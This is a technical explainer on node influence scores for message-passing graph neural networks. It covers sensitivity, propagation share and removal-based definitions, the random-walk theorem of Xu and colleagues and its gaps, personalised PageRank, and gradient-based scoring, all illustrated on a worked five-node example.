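# Node influence scores for explaining the predictions of message-passing graph neural networks

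## How a graph network predicts, and four meanings of node influence

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that consists of items, called nodes, and the links between them, such as papers and their citations or atoms and their chemical bonds. A message-passing GNN stores a list of numbers for each node and updates it in rounds, each time combining it with the lists of the neighbouring nodes. A prediction about one node therefore depends on the nodes around it as well as on its own data. Node influence scores measure how much each surrounding node counts towards the prediction. Researchers use "influence" in at least four senses, and a score that is right in one sense can be wrong in another.

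### Graphs and node classification

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, tested their network mainly on citation graphs, where the nodes are documents and the edges are citations, whose direction they ignored. Each node has a feature vector, which is a list of numbers that describes it. In these graphs, the vector records the words in the document. Cora, the smallest of their citation graphs, has 2,708 documents, 5,429 links, 1,433 word features and seven classes.

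Node classification means predicting the classes of unlabelled nodes. Kipf and Welling trained their network on only 20 labelled documents per class. For the Cora dataset, that meant 140 labelled documents, but the network also received the words and links of all 2,708 documents. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions fit the labelled documents, and the network then classifies the rest.

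A graph of five nodes is small enough to follow by hand. This one has two classes, A and B. Each node's feature vector has one entry for each of three words, which is 1 if the node contains the word and 0 otherwise.

| Node | Linked to | Word features | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | a, b | (0, 0, 1) | A |
| a | t | (0, 1, 0) | B |
| b | t, c, d | (1, 0, 1) | A |
| c | b | (1, 0, 0) | A |
| d | b | (0, 1, 1) | B |

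The target node, t, is the one whose prediction needs explaining. A source node is any node whose influence on t is being considered, including t itself. Distance in a graph is measured in edges, or hops. Nodes a and b are one hop from t, and c and d are two hops away.

### One layer of message passing

The name "message passing" comes from *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), which described at least eight existing models with a single scheme. A message function computes what passes along each edge, and an update function computes a node's new vector from its old vector and incoming messages. Architectures differ in which functions they use.

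In a simple version, a layer takes the average of the vectors of a node and its neighbours, multiplies that average by a matrix of trained weights, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, write it in this form:

$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W_l \cdot \frac{1}{d_v}\sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

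Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node v after layer l, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is its feature vector. The set N(v) contains v and its neighbours, and $d_v$ is its size. Each of the five nodes in the example has a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself, which includes the node in its own average. All nodes update at the same time and share the weight matrix $W_l$.

At t, the first average is over t, a and b and equals (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). The first word does not occur in t, so the 1/3 in the first entry comes from b.

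A second layer repeats the operation on the new vectors. By then the vector of b contains information from c and d, so t receives some of it even though no edge joins them to t. A node's receptive field is the set of nodes that can affect its output, and with k layers it extends k hops. After two layers, the output at t can depend on every node in the example graph, but the output at a cannot depend on c or d, which are three hops away.

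Bianchi (2026), in *Reachability is not enough*, proves the general result that if no route through the computation crosses more than T edges, the output at a node is independent of every input more than T hops away. A node inside the receptive field may affect the output strongly, weakly or not at all, depending on what the network learned. In Bianchi's controlled tasks, models with similar reach used distant nodes very differently. The receptive field can therefore rule out nodes as sources of influence, but cannot show that a node has any. It is also often small, as Xu and colleagues note that the graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling did best with two layers and worse with more.

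### Other ways of weighting the neighbours

A plain average gives every node in N(v) the same weight, $1/d_v$. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling instead uses a symmetric normalisation, which gives neighbour u the weight $1/\sqrt{d_v d_u}$, so neighbours with many links count for less. At t, the plain average gives t, a and b one third each. The GCN rule gives 0.33 to t, 0.41 to a, which has only one link, and 0.29 to b, which has three. These weights add up to 1.03, so the result is only approximately an average.

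Both rules fix the weights from the graph before training starts. The graph attention network (GAT), which Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues introduced in *Graph Attention Networks* (2017), computes them from the features. For each pair of linked nodes, the layer multiplies both vectors by the weight matrix, joins the results end to end, and passes them through a small trained function that returns one number, $e_{vu}$. A softmax then turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

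$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{k \in N(v)} \exp(e_{vk})}$$

With suitable training, such a layer could give b most of the weight at t and a almost none. The rest of the layer stays much as before, so *Learnable Graph Convolutional Attention Networks* (2022) uses one layer formula for GCN, GAT and a later variant of GAT, and distinguishes them by how they set the coefficients.

An attention weight belongs to one edge in one layer, so it can't serve directly as a score for one node's influence on another. The pair t and c has no attention weight, since c reaches t only through b, and a layer with several attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) has several weights for every edge. Calculating the influence of c on t from these weights takes a further step, which also has to include the weight matrices. Veličković and colleagues do describe the number $e_{vu}$ as the importance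 of u's features to v, and suggest that analysing the attention weights may help interpretation.

Whichever weights a layer uses, mixing in the neighbours helps most when they resemble the node. The tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called homophily. Wang and Leskovec (2020), in *Unifying Graph Convolutional Neural Networks and Label Propagation*, prove that one averaging step never increases the overall distance between the vectors of linked nodes. This draws the vectors within each class together if edges join only nodes of the same class, but draws the vectors of different classes together if many edges cross between classes. Kipf and Welling had already warned that an edge need not mean similarity, when discussing older methods that force linked nodes towards the same label. In the example, two of the four edges, t-b and b-c, join nodes of the same class.

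### The model and the margin at t

The final step of a classifier produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes. It shows how clear the decision was, and the prediction changes when the margin changes sign.

The example needs only a model without ReLUs, which averages the node features twice and then scores the result. Without ReLUs, all the weight matrices merge into one, so the network reduces to smoothing the features over the graph and applying a linear classifier, as *A Unifying Generative Model for Graph Learning Algorithms* (2021) describes. The published model of this type is Simple Graph Convolution (SGC), which uses symmetric normalisation instead of the example's plain average. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *Characterizing the Influence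 of Graph Elements* that SGC performs competitively on various tasks.

With two classes, a single weight vector w gives the score of A minus the score of B. In the example, w = (3, −1, 0), so the first word counts toward A, the second counts less strongly toward B, and the third has no effect. The margin at t is 17/36, or about 0.47, which is positive, so the model correctly classifies t as A.

### Four meanings of influence

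One can now ask how much d, say, influenced that result. Published definitions of influence answer at least four different questions.

**Sensitivity** is how much the output at t would change if the features of d changed slightly. Xu and colleagues define influence as the effect of a change in one node's input features on another node's vector in the last layer, and they compute it from the derivatives of the trained model. Bianchi uses the same idea but tracks a single number, such as the margin, instead of the whole vector. Wang and Leskovec apply it to label propagation, an older method that passes known labels along the edges, and measure the effect of changing the source node's label.

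**Share of propagation** is the proportion of what arrives at t through the averaging that comes from d. It depends only on the graph and the averaging rule, not on the words in d or the weight vector w. *Dynamic Shapley Computation* (2026) uses "propagation influence" in this sense to pick out the training nodes that matter for a given target. It measures this influence with personalised PageRank, the long-run distribution of a random walk that returns to its starting node with a fixed probability at each step.

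**Removal when the model runs** measures how much the output at t would change if d were missing from the graph and the trained weights stayed the same. In *Fast Inference of Removal-Based Node Influence*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) consider a network that predicts the polarity of Twitter accounts, and ask how the predictions for the other accounts would change if one account disappeared. The direct method, which *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes, is to delete each node in turn, run the trained network on the remaining graph, and take the difference in predictions. Li and colleagues want one score for each deleted node's effect on all the others, whereas an explanation of t needs only the change at t.

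**Removal before training.** Chen and colleagues study how the model itself would differ if d had never been in the training graph. The exact answer requires retraining without the node, but they derive an estimate that avoids this. Deleting a node affects the weights in two ways. If the node had a label, its term disappears from the training objective. Its edges also disappear, which changes the vectors of the nodes around it, so even an unlabelled node can affect the weights. The ordinary influence function, a formula from robust statistics for the effect of dropping one training example, treats examples as independent. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) therefore finds it insufficient for graphs.

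The two kinds of removal are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary, and a change to the graph can have both effects at once. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) splits the effect of an edge edit into a parameter shift, caused by the different weights that training would produce, and message propagation, caused by the altered routes through the graph. In the five-node example, only the message-propagation part is defined, because the weights w are given without the labelled nodes and training objective that produced them.

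### Which node comes first

Papers also differ in which node they write first. Xu and colleagues put the target first, writing I(x, y) for the influence of y on x. Wang and Leskovec follow that order in their definition, although in their introduction they refer to the derivative of $v_b$ with respect to $v_a$, which makes $v_a$ the source. *GNN-as-Judge* (2026) puts the source first, writing $I_{v_i,v_j}$ for the influence of $v_i$ on $v_j$.

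Swapping the source and target in an influence formula can change the score, because influence need not be equal in both directions. In a plain average, a has a weight of 1/3 at t, while t has a weight of 1/2 at a, because a averages over only itself and one neighbour. The GCN's symmetric weights are the same in both directions for a single edge, so the mistake can go unnoticed until someone divides the scores by their total at each target.

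### Which question "why this prediction?" asks

Someone who wants to know why t came out as A is asking about a prediction that a trained model has already made. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey of explanation methods by Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), lists the usual forms of this question: which input nodes, which edges or which node features are more important? Because the weights are fixed, removal before training addresses a different question, how the model came to weigh the words as it does. That question matters when deciding which documents to leave out of the next training run. The share of propagation also doesn't answer the original question on its own, because d would get the same score whatever words it contained.

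Sensitivity at least concerns the right model and input, but Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) caution in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, as Yuan and colleagues do, that it does not accurately reflect importance. The linear example shows why. A node with none of the three words would add nothing to the margin at t, but the margin could still be highly sensitive to that node, because adding a word there would change the margin.

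Removing the source when the model runs comes closest to what the user wants, because it compares the prediction with what the same model would have produced without the source. But removing a also makes t average over two nodes instead of three, so part of the measured change would come from the extra weight on t and b.

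## Computing influence from the graph alone with random walks

The sensitivity of a prediction depends on the trained weights, while the share of propagation depends only on the graph and the averaging rule. Still, the two agree in some networks. Xu and colleagues proved that, if a network averages over neighbours and its ReLUs meet a certain condition, the expected sensitivity of a target to each source is proportional to the probability that a random walk from the target ends at that source. Under these assumptions, one can estimate influence before training a model, and later methods do this on graphs too large to process at once. But the condition does not hold for trained networks, and the proof establishes a slightly different result from the stated theorem.

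### The influence score and the influence distribution

Let x be the target and y the source in a network with k layers. The derivatives of the last-layer vector of x with respect to the features of y form a table, the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th output number of x changes when the j-th feature of y changes. Xu and colleagues define the influence score of y on x as the sum of the absolute values of all these entries, and the influence distribution of x as the scores divided by their total:

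$$I(x,y)=\sum_i\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial h^{(k)}_{x,i}}{\partial h^{(0)}_{y,j}}\right| \qquad\qquad I_x(y)=\frac{I(x,y)}{\sum_z I(x,z)}$$

The score uses absolute values, so positive and negative effects both add to it. It measures how strongly y can move the output of x, but not in which direction. Dividing by the total makes targets comparable, so a value of 0.2 always means a fifth of the target's sensitivity. Dividing also discards the overall scale, so a target that barely responds to any of its sources still has a distribution that adds up to 1.

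### A two-step walk from t

The random walk in the theorem uses the graph with self-loops. At each step, a walker at node v moves to one of the $d_v$ members of N(v), including v itself, choosing each with probability $1/d_v$. The plain average also gives each of these nodes weight $1/d_v$. The random-walk score of a source is the probability that a k-step walk from the target ends at that source.

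In the five-node example, the first step from t leads to t, a or b with probability 1/3 each. The second step has three equally likely options from t, two from a and four from b. The walker can end at a by staying at t and then moving to a, with probability (1/3)(1/3), or by moving to a and then staying there, with probability (1/3)(1/2), for a total of 10/36. It can reach c only through b, with probability (1/3)(1/4) = 3/36. The scores are 13/36 for t, 10/36 for a, 7/36 for b and 3/36 each for c and d.

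The walk starts at the target t, even though information travels towards it, because t averages over its neighbours, which have averaged over theirs. Tracing these averages back to their inputs means walking outwards from t. Starting at the source gives a different probability. A two-step walk from a ends at t with probability 15/36, compared with 10/36 for a walk from t to a.

### Why the expected derivatives follow the walk

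Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues concerns a k-layer network with plain averaging. Its claim is that, if all paths through the network's computation are active with the same probability, the influence distribution of x is equivalent, in expectation, to the k-step random-walk distribution from x. The proof begins with the chain rule for one layer:

$$\frac{\partial h_x^{(l)}}{\partial h_y^{(0)}} = \frac{1}{d_x}\,R_x^{(l)}\,W_l\sum_{z\in N(x)}\frac{\partial h_z^{(l-1)}}{\partial h_y^{(0)}}$$

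The factor $1/d_x$ comes from the average, and $W_l$ comes from the trained weights. $R_x^{(l)}$ is a diagonal matrix with one diagonal entry for each neuron, meaning each entry of the vector at x. The diagonal entry is 1 if the input to that neuron's ReLU is positive and 0 otherwise.

The formula expresses the derivative at x through the derivatives at the members of N(x) one layer earlier. Applying it k times leads down to the input features, where only y itself depends on the features of y. The surviving terms are the paths of k steps from x to y. Writing such a path p as $v_k, v_{k-1}, \dots, v_0$, with $v_k = x$ and $v_0 = y$, gives

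$$\frac{\partial h_x^{(k)}}{\partial h_y^{(0)}} = \sum_{p}\;\prod_{l=k}^{1}\frac{1}{d_{v_l}}\,R_{v_l}^{(l)}\,W_l$$

Up to this point the result is exact for any trained network of this type. Within each path through the graph, a single entry of the Jacobian is again a sum, this time over routes through the neurons, which lead from one input feature to one output number. A route contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on, and nothing if any of them is off. The proof now assumes that each route is on with the same probability ρ. Taking the expected value replaces every on-off factor by ρ:

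$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_x^{(k)}}{\partial h_y^{(0)}}\right] = \rho\; W_k\cdots W_1\,\sum_{p}\prod_{l=k}^{1}\frac{1}{d_{v_l}}$$

The product of $1/d$ along a path is the probability that a random walker takes that path, so the sum over paths is the random-walk score of y. This sum is the only part of the expression that depends on the source. Dividing the scores by their total cancels ρ and the weight matrices, leaving the walk probabilities, which already add up to 1.

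The linear model in the example satisfies the theorem without any assumption because it has no ReLUs, so every route is always on. The derivatives of the margin at t with respect to the three word features of a source are the random-walk score of that source times (3, −1, 0). Their absolute values add up to four times the score, and the 4 cancels when the influences are normalized. The influence distribution at t is therefore exactly 13/36, 10/36, 7/36, 3/36 and 3/36.

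### The activation assumption

In a trained network with ReLUs, the routes do not all have the same probability of being on. For a given input, each ReLU is on or off depending on the weights and the features of nearby nodes. Routes also share ReLUs, so a single neuron can switch off many routes at once. Xu and colleagues adapted the assumption of equal probabilities from theoretical studies of ordinary deep networks, and they describe their assumptions as somewhat simplifying.

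A variant of the example shows that a network's influence distribution can differ greatly from the random-walk scores. If the first layer has ReLUs, and all of its neurons are on at t and a but off at b, then every path whose middle node is b contributes nothing. Nodes c and d have no other path to t, so their influence falls from 1/12 each to zero. The distribution becomes 5/12 for t, 5/12 for a and 1/6 for b, while the random-walk scores do not change.

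The evidence that real networks stay close to the random walk is visual. Xu and colleagues compared heat maps of the influence distributions in trained GCNs with heat maps of random walks from the same nodes, and judged that the theory was close to practice. Trained models are the right ones to test, but the maps cover only example nodes and don't measure the error over all the targets in a graph.

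### Absolute values and cancellation

The proof would have a second problem even if the activation assumption were true. The definition takes the absolute value of each derivative, so the expected influence score is an average of absolute values. The proof instead averages the signed derivatives, so positive and negative contributions can cancel.

Two sources can have equal random-walk scores and equal activation probabilities but differ in expected influence. Suppose a network has one input feature, two hidden neurons and one output number. The route through the first neuron has weight 2, the route through the second has weight −1, and each is active half the time, independently of the others. Source y has a single path to the target, with walk probability 1/12. Source z has two paths through different nodes, each with probability 1/24, so its random-walk score is also 1/12. The expected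 derivative is 1/24 for both sources, as the proof predicts. But the expected absolute value is 1/12 for y and only 1/16 for z, because contributions of opposite sign can also cancel across z's two paths.

The 2018 paper also gives a matrix formula for the influence distribution that sums the signed entries of the Jacobian. In the linear example, keeping the signs makes no difference because the common factor 3 − 1 = 2 cancels. With weights (1, −1, 0), however, the signed sum would be zero for every source, and the formula would divide zero by zero even though the model's output depends on both words.

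Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *RIM*, use a definition that fits the proof better. Their influence score is the L1 norm of the expected Jacobian, that is, the sum of the absolute values of its entries after averaging:

$$\hat I(x,y)=\left\lVert\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_x^{(k)}}{\partial h_y^{(0)}}\right]\right\rVert_1$$

Since the expected Jacobian is the same matrix for every source, multiplied by the source's random-walk score, its norm is exactly proportional to that score. The change of order has a cost. A source whose derivative is +1 in half of the activation patterns and −1 in the other half gets a score of zero, although the output responds to it in every pattern. Zhang and colleagues accept such averages for a practical reason. They choose which nodes to pay for labelling before a good model exists, and the walk lets them do this without training one. (They define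 a matching score for the influence of labels.)

Later papers use different versions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BANGS*, also take absolute values of the expected Jacobian. Gasteiger, Qian and Günnemann (2022), in *Influence-Based Mini-Batching for Graph Neural Networks*, keep the 2018 definition, but their proof replaces the expected signed derivative with the expected absolute value without justifying the step. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Structure*, include the absolute values in the normalised formula, but their denominator sums the target's influence on other nodes instead of the influence it receives. With the example's random-walk scores, the values at t would then sum to 0.85.

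Another gap in the proof is that it divides the expected scores by their expected total. The result need not equal the expected value of the influence distribution, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. The proof does establish that the expected Jacobians of the sources are proportional to their random-walk scores.

### A cap on sensitivity

The exact sum over paths supports another result, which holds for every trained network of this type. A ReLU can block a route but cannot amplify it, so no route contributes more than the absolute value of the product of its weights. Let P be the matrix of one-step walk probabilities, so that the entry of $P^k$ for x and y is the random-walk score of y after k steps. Then, whatever the state of the ReLUs,

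$$I(x,y)\;\le\; C\,\big(P^k\big)_{xy}$$

Here C is the sum of all entries in the product of the weight matrices, after replacing each weight by its absolute value. It is the same for every source.

Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Over-Squashing and Bottlenecks on Graphs via Curvature*, prove a bound of this kind for message-passing networks in general. They require only that the derivatives of the message and update functions stay below fixed constants. In their bound, these constants replace the weights, and powers of the normalised adjacency matrix (which lists the links and their weights) replace $P^k$.

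The bound is only an upper limit on influence. In the example, the influence score of c cannot exceed C/12, whatever the ReLU states. The limit for a is higher, at 10C/36, but its actual score could be anything from zero to that value. The bound can also be loose, since C does not account for cancellation between positive and negative weights.

The ceiling also does not apply to the influence distribution. When the neurons at b were off, no influence score rose, but a's share of the total increased from 10/36 to 15/36 because the total had shrunk. A low random-walk score therefore guarantees a low ceiling on a source's sensitivity, but does not limit its share of the total.

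### Choosing the walk

The theorem sets the number of steps equal to the number of layers and the step probabilities equal to the averaging weights. Other architectures call for other walks, and some users prefer a walk that does not depend on the number of layers. The choice changes the scores at t considerably:

| Walk from t | t | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, plain average | 0.361 | 0.278 | 0.194 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
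| Two steps, GCN weights, rescaled | 0.336 | 0.317 | 0.157 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Two lazy steps | 0.450 | 0.260 | 0.230 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Half one step, half two steps | 0.347 | 0.306 | 0.264 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Personalised PageRank, return probability 0.2 | 0.439 | 0.195 | 0.220 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Limit of a long plain walk | 0.231 | 0.154 | 0.308 | 0.154 | 0.154 |

Two steps of a random walk can cover a handful of nodes or most of a graph. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a social network from Google Plus, which has a densely linked core and sparse, tree-like outskirts. A walk from the core soon covers almost the whole graph, while a walk from the outskirts covers a small fraction of it until, after five steps, it reaches the core and spreads quickly. In an expander, a graph as well connected as that core, the walk's distribution over nodes becomes nearly uniform after a number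 of steps that grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. Every node then has almost the same influence on every other, which helps to explain why adding layers can make nodes harder to tell apart.

**Averaging weights.** The GCN divides by $\sqrt{d_v d_u}$ instead of $d_v$. Along a path, this changes only the factors for the two end nodes. It multiplies the random-walk score of each source y by $\sqrt{d_x/d_y}$, and the scores must then be rescaled to add up to 1. At t this favours a over b. Xu and colleagues call the difference small, especially when the target and source have similar numbers of links, but it can be large for hubs. If the target has three links and the source has 99, the factor is $\sqrt{4/100}$, so the source's score falls to a fifth of its value before rescaling. In an attention network, the learned weights would replace the equal step probabilities, but only a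 trained model can supply them.

**Lazy walks.** A residual connection adds a node's previous vector to the output of each layer, which gives the node's own information an extra path through the network. The matching random walk is lazy, meaning that it has an extra probability of staying where it is at each step. Xu and colleagues compared a GCN with residual connections to a walk with a lazy factor of 0.4. If the walk from t stays put with probability 0.4 at each step and otherwise moves as before, the score for t itself rises from 0.361 to 0.450, and the scores for c and d each fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

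The match can only be approximate because a path that skips a layer also skips that layer's weight matrix, so paths with different numbers of steps have different products of weights. The factor that cancelled in the proof of Theorem 1 is therefore no longer the same for all sources, and the right amount of laziness depends on the trained weights.

In a jumping-knowledge network, which Xu and colleagues proposed in the same paper, a node's final vector is computed from the outputs of all layers. With max-pooling, each entry is the largest value that any layer produced for that entry. They state in Proposition 1 that the influence score then corresponds, in expectation, to a mixture of walks of 0 to k steps. Apart from a scaling factor, the weight of each length depends on how many entries come from the corresponding layer. If half the entries of t's final vector came from the first layer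 and half from the second, with equal scaling, the scores would be those in the fourth row of the table.

The graph alone determines the components of this mixture, but their weights vary from node to node and depend on values that the trained network computes. Xu and colleagues found that a six-layer network of this kind kept influence within a node's small community when the node was in a tree-like region, but put most of it on the node itself when the node was attached to a hub.

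### Personalised PageRank

With a plain walk, letting the number of steps grow without limit removes the score's dependence on the number of layers, but also its dependence on the target. On a connected graph with self-loops, the probability of being at node $v$ approaches $d_v$ divided by its sum over all nodes, wherever the walk starts. In the example, the limit is 3/13 for t, 4/13 for b and 2/13 for each of the others. Because these scores are the same for every target, they cannot explain a prediction about a particular one.

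Personalised PageRank avoids this, because its walker returns to the target with a fixed probability α at each step. The long-run probabilities for all pairs of targets and sources form the matrix

$$\Pi=\alpha\big(I-(1-\alpha)P\big)^{-1}=\alpha\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\alpha)^k P^k$$

where I is the identity matrix. The sum on the right shows that personalised PageRank is also a mixture of walk lengths, with weights that shrink by a factor of 1 − α for each additional step. Wang and colleagues write that the random-walk distribution turns into personalised PageRank as the number of steps goes to infinity, which is true only of a walk with returns.

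With α = 0.2, the scores at t are 18/41 for t, 8/41 for a, 9/41 for b and 3/41 each for c and d. Node b now ranks above a, whereas a scored well above b in the two-step walk. A walker who reaches a can only stay there or return to t, so a scores high after two steps. Over longer walks, b's score rises because b has more links and walkers who move on to c or d must return through it.

The return probability sets how local the score is. A value near 1 leaves almost all the weight on the target, while a value near 0 gives scores close to those of the long plain walk. At 0.2, walks of more than two steps account for 0.8³, or about 51%, of the total weight, although a two-layer network has no paths of that length. In a larger graph, personalised PageRank would also give positive scores to nodes outside the receptive field, which cannot affect the output. Cutting the walk off at the number of layers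 would remove this error, but the scores would again depend on depth.

### Selecting nodes for large graphs

When a graph does not fit in memory, a network must process it in batches. Gasteiger and colleagues distinguish between a batch's output nodes, for which the network makes predictions, and its auxiliary nodes, which only provide input. They use personalised PageRank to find the auxiliary nodes that matter most to the output nodes.

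The justification is a theorem that keeping the sources with the largest influence scores minimises the expected difference between the full output and the approximation that leaves the other nodes out. The theorem relies on the assumption about ReLUs and also assumes that all nodes have the same expected features. This second assumption ignores differences between nodes, such as the different words in two documents. That is reasonable when choosing nodes before seeing a model, but less so when explaining a particular prediction.

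Inverting the matrix in the formula for Π is not feasible on a large graph, so Gasteiger and colleagues use an approximation that explores only the neighbourhood of each output node. Its running time for one node is proportional to 1/(εα), where ε sets the accuracy, and does not depend on the size of the graph. The error at a source is at most ε times its number of links. Since the scores involve no trained weights, they can be computed once before training and reused in all later runs. On the citation graph ogbn-arxiv, this preparation took 1.3% of the training time of a GCN over ten runs.

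The experiments covered four large graphs and three architectures (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE). Every method used the same trained models. The random-walk method gave the best trade-off between accuracy and prediction time in all settings, and was up to 130 times faster than earlier methods of similar accuracy. It also worked for GAT, even though GAT's attention weights differ from the equal weights that the walk assumes.

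The result supports using personalised PageRank as a filter. A network given only the highest-scoring nodes still predicts well, so those nodes together contain most of the information needed for the prediction. Choosing auxiliary nodes this way also gave consistently better results than Cluster-GCN, an earlier method that uses a whole piece of a partitioned graph as the batch. These results do not show whether the scores rank the selected nodes correctly. Gasteiger and colleagues report that accuracy was largely insensitive to the method and settings used to pick auxiliary nodes, which suggests that many different rankings of a local neighbourhood would have done about as well. A filter also only has to keep the important nodes, and loses little accuracy by keeping some unimportant ones.

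### Estimating Shapley values of training nodes

Two papers from 2026 use locality in the graph to value training data. Both rely on the Shapley value from game theory. A training node's Shapley value for a test prediction is the average change in the model's performance on that prediction when the node joins the training set, over all possible subsets of the other training nodes. This is a version of removal before training, and computing it exactly would require training a model on every subset.

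In *Local Shapley*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by considering only the training nodes that can matter to a given prediction, called its support set. For a graph network, this is the receptive field. If no other training node has an effect, the restricted calculation gives the exact Shapley value. Otherwise, the error is at most half of the other nodes' combined effect on the contribution of the node being scored, provided that these effects add up at most linearly.

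The second case is normal for graph networks. A labelled node five hops from t cannot send t a message in a two-layer network, but it can still affect the prediction through the trained weights. Yang and colleagues therefore present locality as dependent on the architecture rather than guaranteed in every learning system.

*Dynamic Shapley Computation* builds on the same idea using personalised PageRank. It estimates Shapley values for a new test node from values already computed for other nodes. Each node is described by its vector of personalised PageRank scores. To compare two nodes, the method takes the smaller and the larger of their two scores in each position, and defines the distance as 1 minus the sum of the smaller scores divided by the sum of the larger ones. The estimate for the new node is a weighted average over its nearest neighbours by this distance among nodes with the same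 label.

The test on Cora used a two-layer GCN and compared the estimates with reference values from extensive sampling and retraining. The rank correlation was 0.532, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Choosing neighbours by the distance between word features instead gave a correlation of −0.003. A method that retrains models on sampled subsets reached 0.788 but took about 36 hours per update. The faster method took about a millisecond, not counting the time to compute the initial table of values it needs. All these correlations exclude reference values below 0.001, which are mostly noise.

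The contrast between 0.532 and −0.003 is strong evidence that position in the graph carries information about which training nodes matter, and that word features alone do not. It is weaker evidence that the individual random-walk scores are accurate. The method uses these scores to decide which test nodes resemble each other, so a systematic error, such as too much weight on hubs, could appear in both vectors without affecting the comparison. The paper attributes the weaker results on graph networks to limitations of the distance.

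In a further experiment, the method updated existing Shapley values as new training nodes arrived. The support set varied while the prediction model stayed the same. The rank correlation was 0.705 when the support set was the two-hop neighbourhood and 0.308 when it came from a nearest-neighbour classifier. The two-hop neighbourhood uses no walk probabilities, so much of the benefit comes from knowing which nodes can reach the target.

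## Computing influence from the trained model

The random-walk scores at t are 3/36 for both c and d, although the words in c count toward A and the words in d count toward B. A score must use the trained weights and the node features as well as the graph to separate them. The usual approach is to differentiate the model's output with respect to the features of each source node. In the example's linear model, ranking the nodes by the size of these derivatives still gives the same order as the random walk. Multiplying the derivatives by the features gives a different ranking, in which t drops from first to last.

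### From derivatives to one number per node

Computing influence this way requires choosing an output to differentiate. The last-layer vector that Xu and colleagues use can include parts that the final classifier ignores. In the example, the hidden vector is the twice-averaged word vector, so the third word influences it as much as the first, even though the third word has weight 0 in w. Differentiating the score of a single class avoids this problem, but a word that raises the scores of A and B equally would still have a large influence on A's score without affecting the decision.

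The margin leaves out such shared effects. Bianchi's version subtracts the highest rival score from the score of the correct class rather than the score of the predicted class. The two versions differ when the model is wrong, as at node a, where it predicts A by a margin of 1/12 but the correct class is B. With two classes, switching versions at such a node reverses the sign of every derivative and leaves the sizes unchanged.

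The output can also be the predicted probability, p. With two classes, its derivatives are those of the margin multiplied by p(1 − p). At t, p is about 0.62 and this factor is 0.24, while for a target with a probability of 0.999 it would be 0.001. The factor doesn't change the ranking of sources for one target, but it makes the influence on confident predictions look tiny compared with the influence on uncertain ones.

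Some models need a small change before they can be differentiated. In *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025) worked with molecular graphs whose atoms have whole-number codes as features. The standard model looks these codes up in a table, so its output has no derivative with respect to them. The researchers replaced each code with a vector that has a 1 in the position of that code and 0 elsewhere, which gives an equivalent model that can be differentiated. But the derivatives still describe infinitesimal changes, and an atom's element can't change gradually. For discrete features, Bianchi therefore recommends replacing the value with another one that the task allows and measuring the change in the margin.

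The derivatives for one source form a vector with one entry per feature, or a table if the output is a vector. Xu and colleagues add up the absolute values, while Bianchi takes the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. For the margin, the sum of absolute values is the steepest rate of change when every feature can move by the same amount at once. The Euclidean norm is the steepest rate when the total distance moved is fixed. In the example, the sum is 4 times the random-walk score and the norm is √10 times it, so both give the same influence distribution after dividing by the total. In a non-linear model, the two measures can rank sources differently. For example, a source with derivatives (3, 0, 0) scores 3 on both measures, while one with (2, 2, 0) scores 4 by the sum and 2.83 by the norm.

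*Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) lists further variants from research on why distant information fades in deep graph networks. One sums the influence over all pairs of different nodes to give a single number for the graph. Another treats both directions of influence alike and removes a node's influence on itself and the effect of its number of links. These variants suit comparisons between graphs, but explaining the prediction for t requires a separate score for each source, including t itself, because t's own features may be the main reason for its prediction.

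### Many targets and limited memory

A backward pass computes the derivatives by applying the chain rule from the output back through the layers to the inputs. One pass gives the derivatives of a single number, such as the margin at t, with respect to every feature of every node. With a fixed number of layers, its running time is proportional to the number of edges times the number of features.

Adding up the margins of several targets and running a single pass gives each source one combined result for all the targets it influences, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. In the example, the random-walk score of b is 14/72 at t and 27/72 at c. A joint pass gives b the gradient (41/72)w, which does not show how much belongs to each target. Llorente, Boal and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, call this the "gradient-mixing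 problem". The standard solution is to run one forward and one backward pass per target, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of nodes explained.

Two targets can be explained in the same pass if no source can influence both. In a network with k layers, this is true of targets more than 2k hops apart. Llorente and colleagues create this separation artificially by cutting the graph into clusters and giving each cluster its own copies of the outside nodes that its members need for their predictions. They then explain one target from each cluster per pass. With 16 clusters, the time for computing plain gradients for all nodes of Cora in an attention network fell from 28.4 to 4.3 seconds. On PubMed, a larger citation graph, it fell from 401 to 182 seconds.

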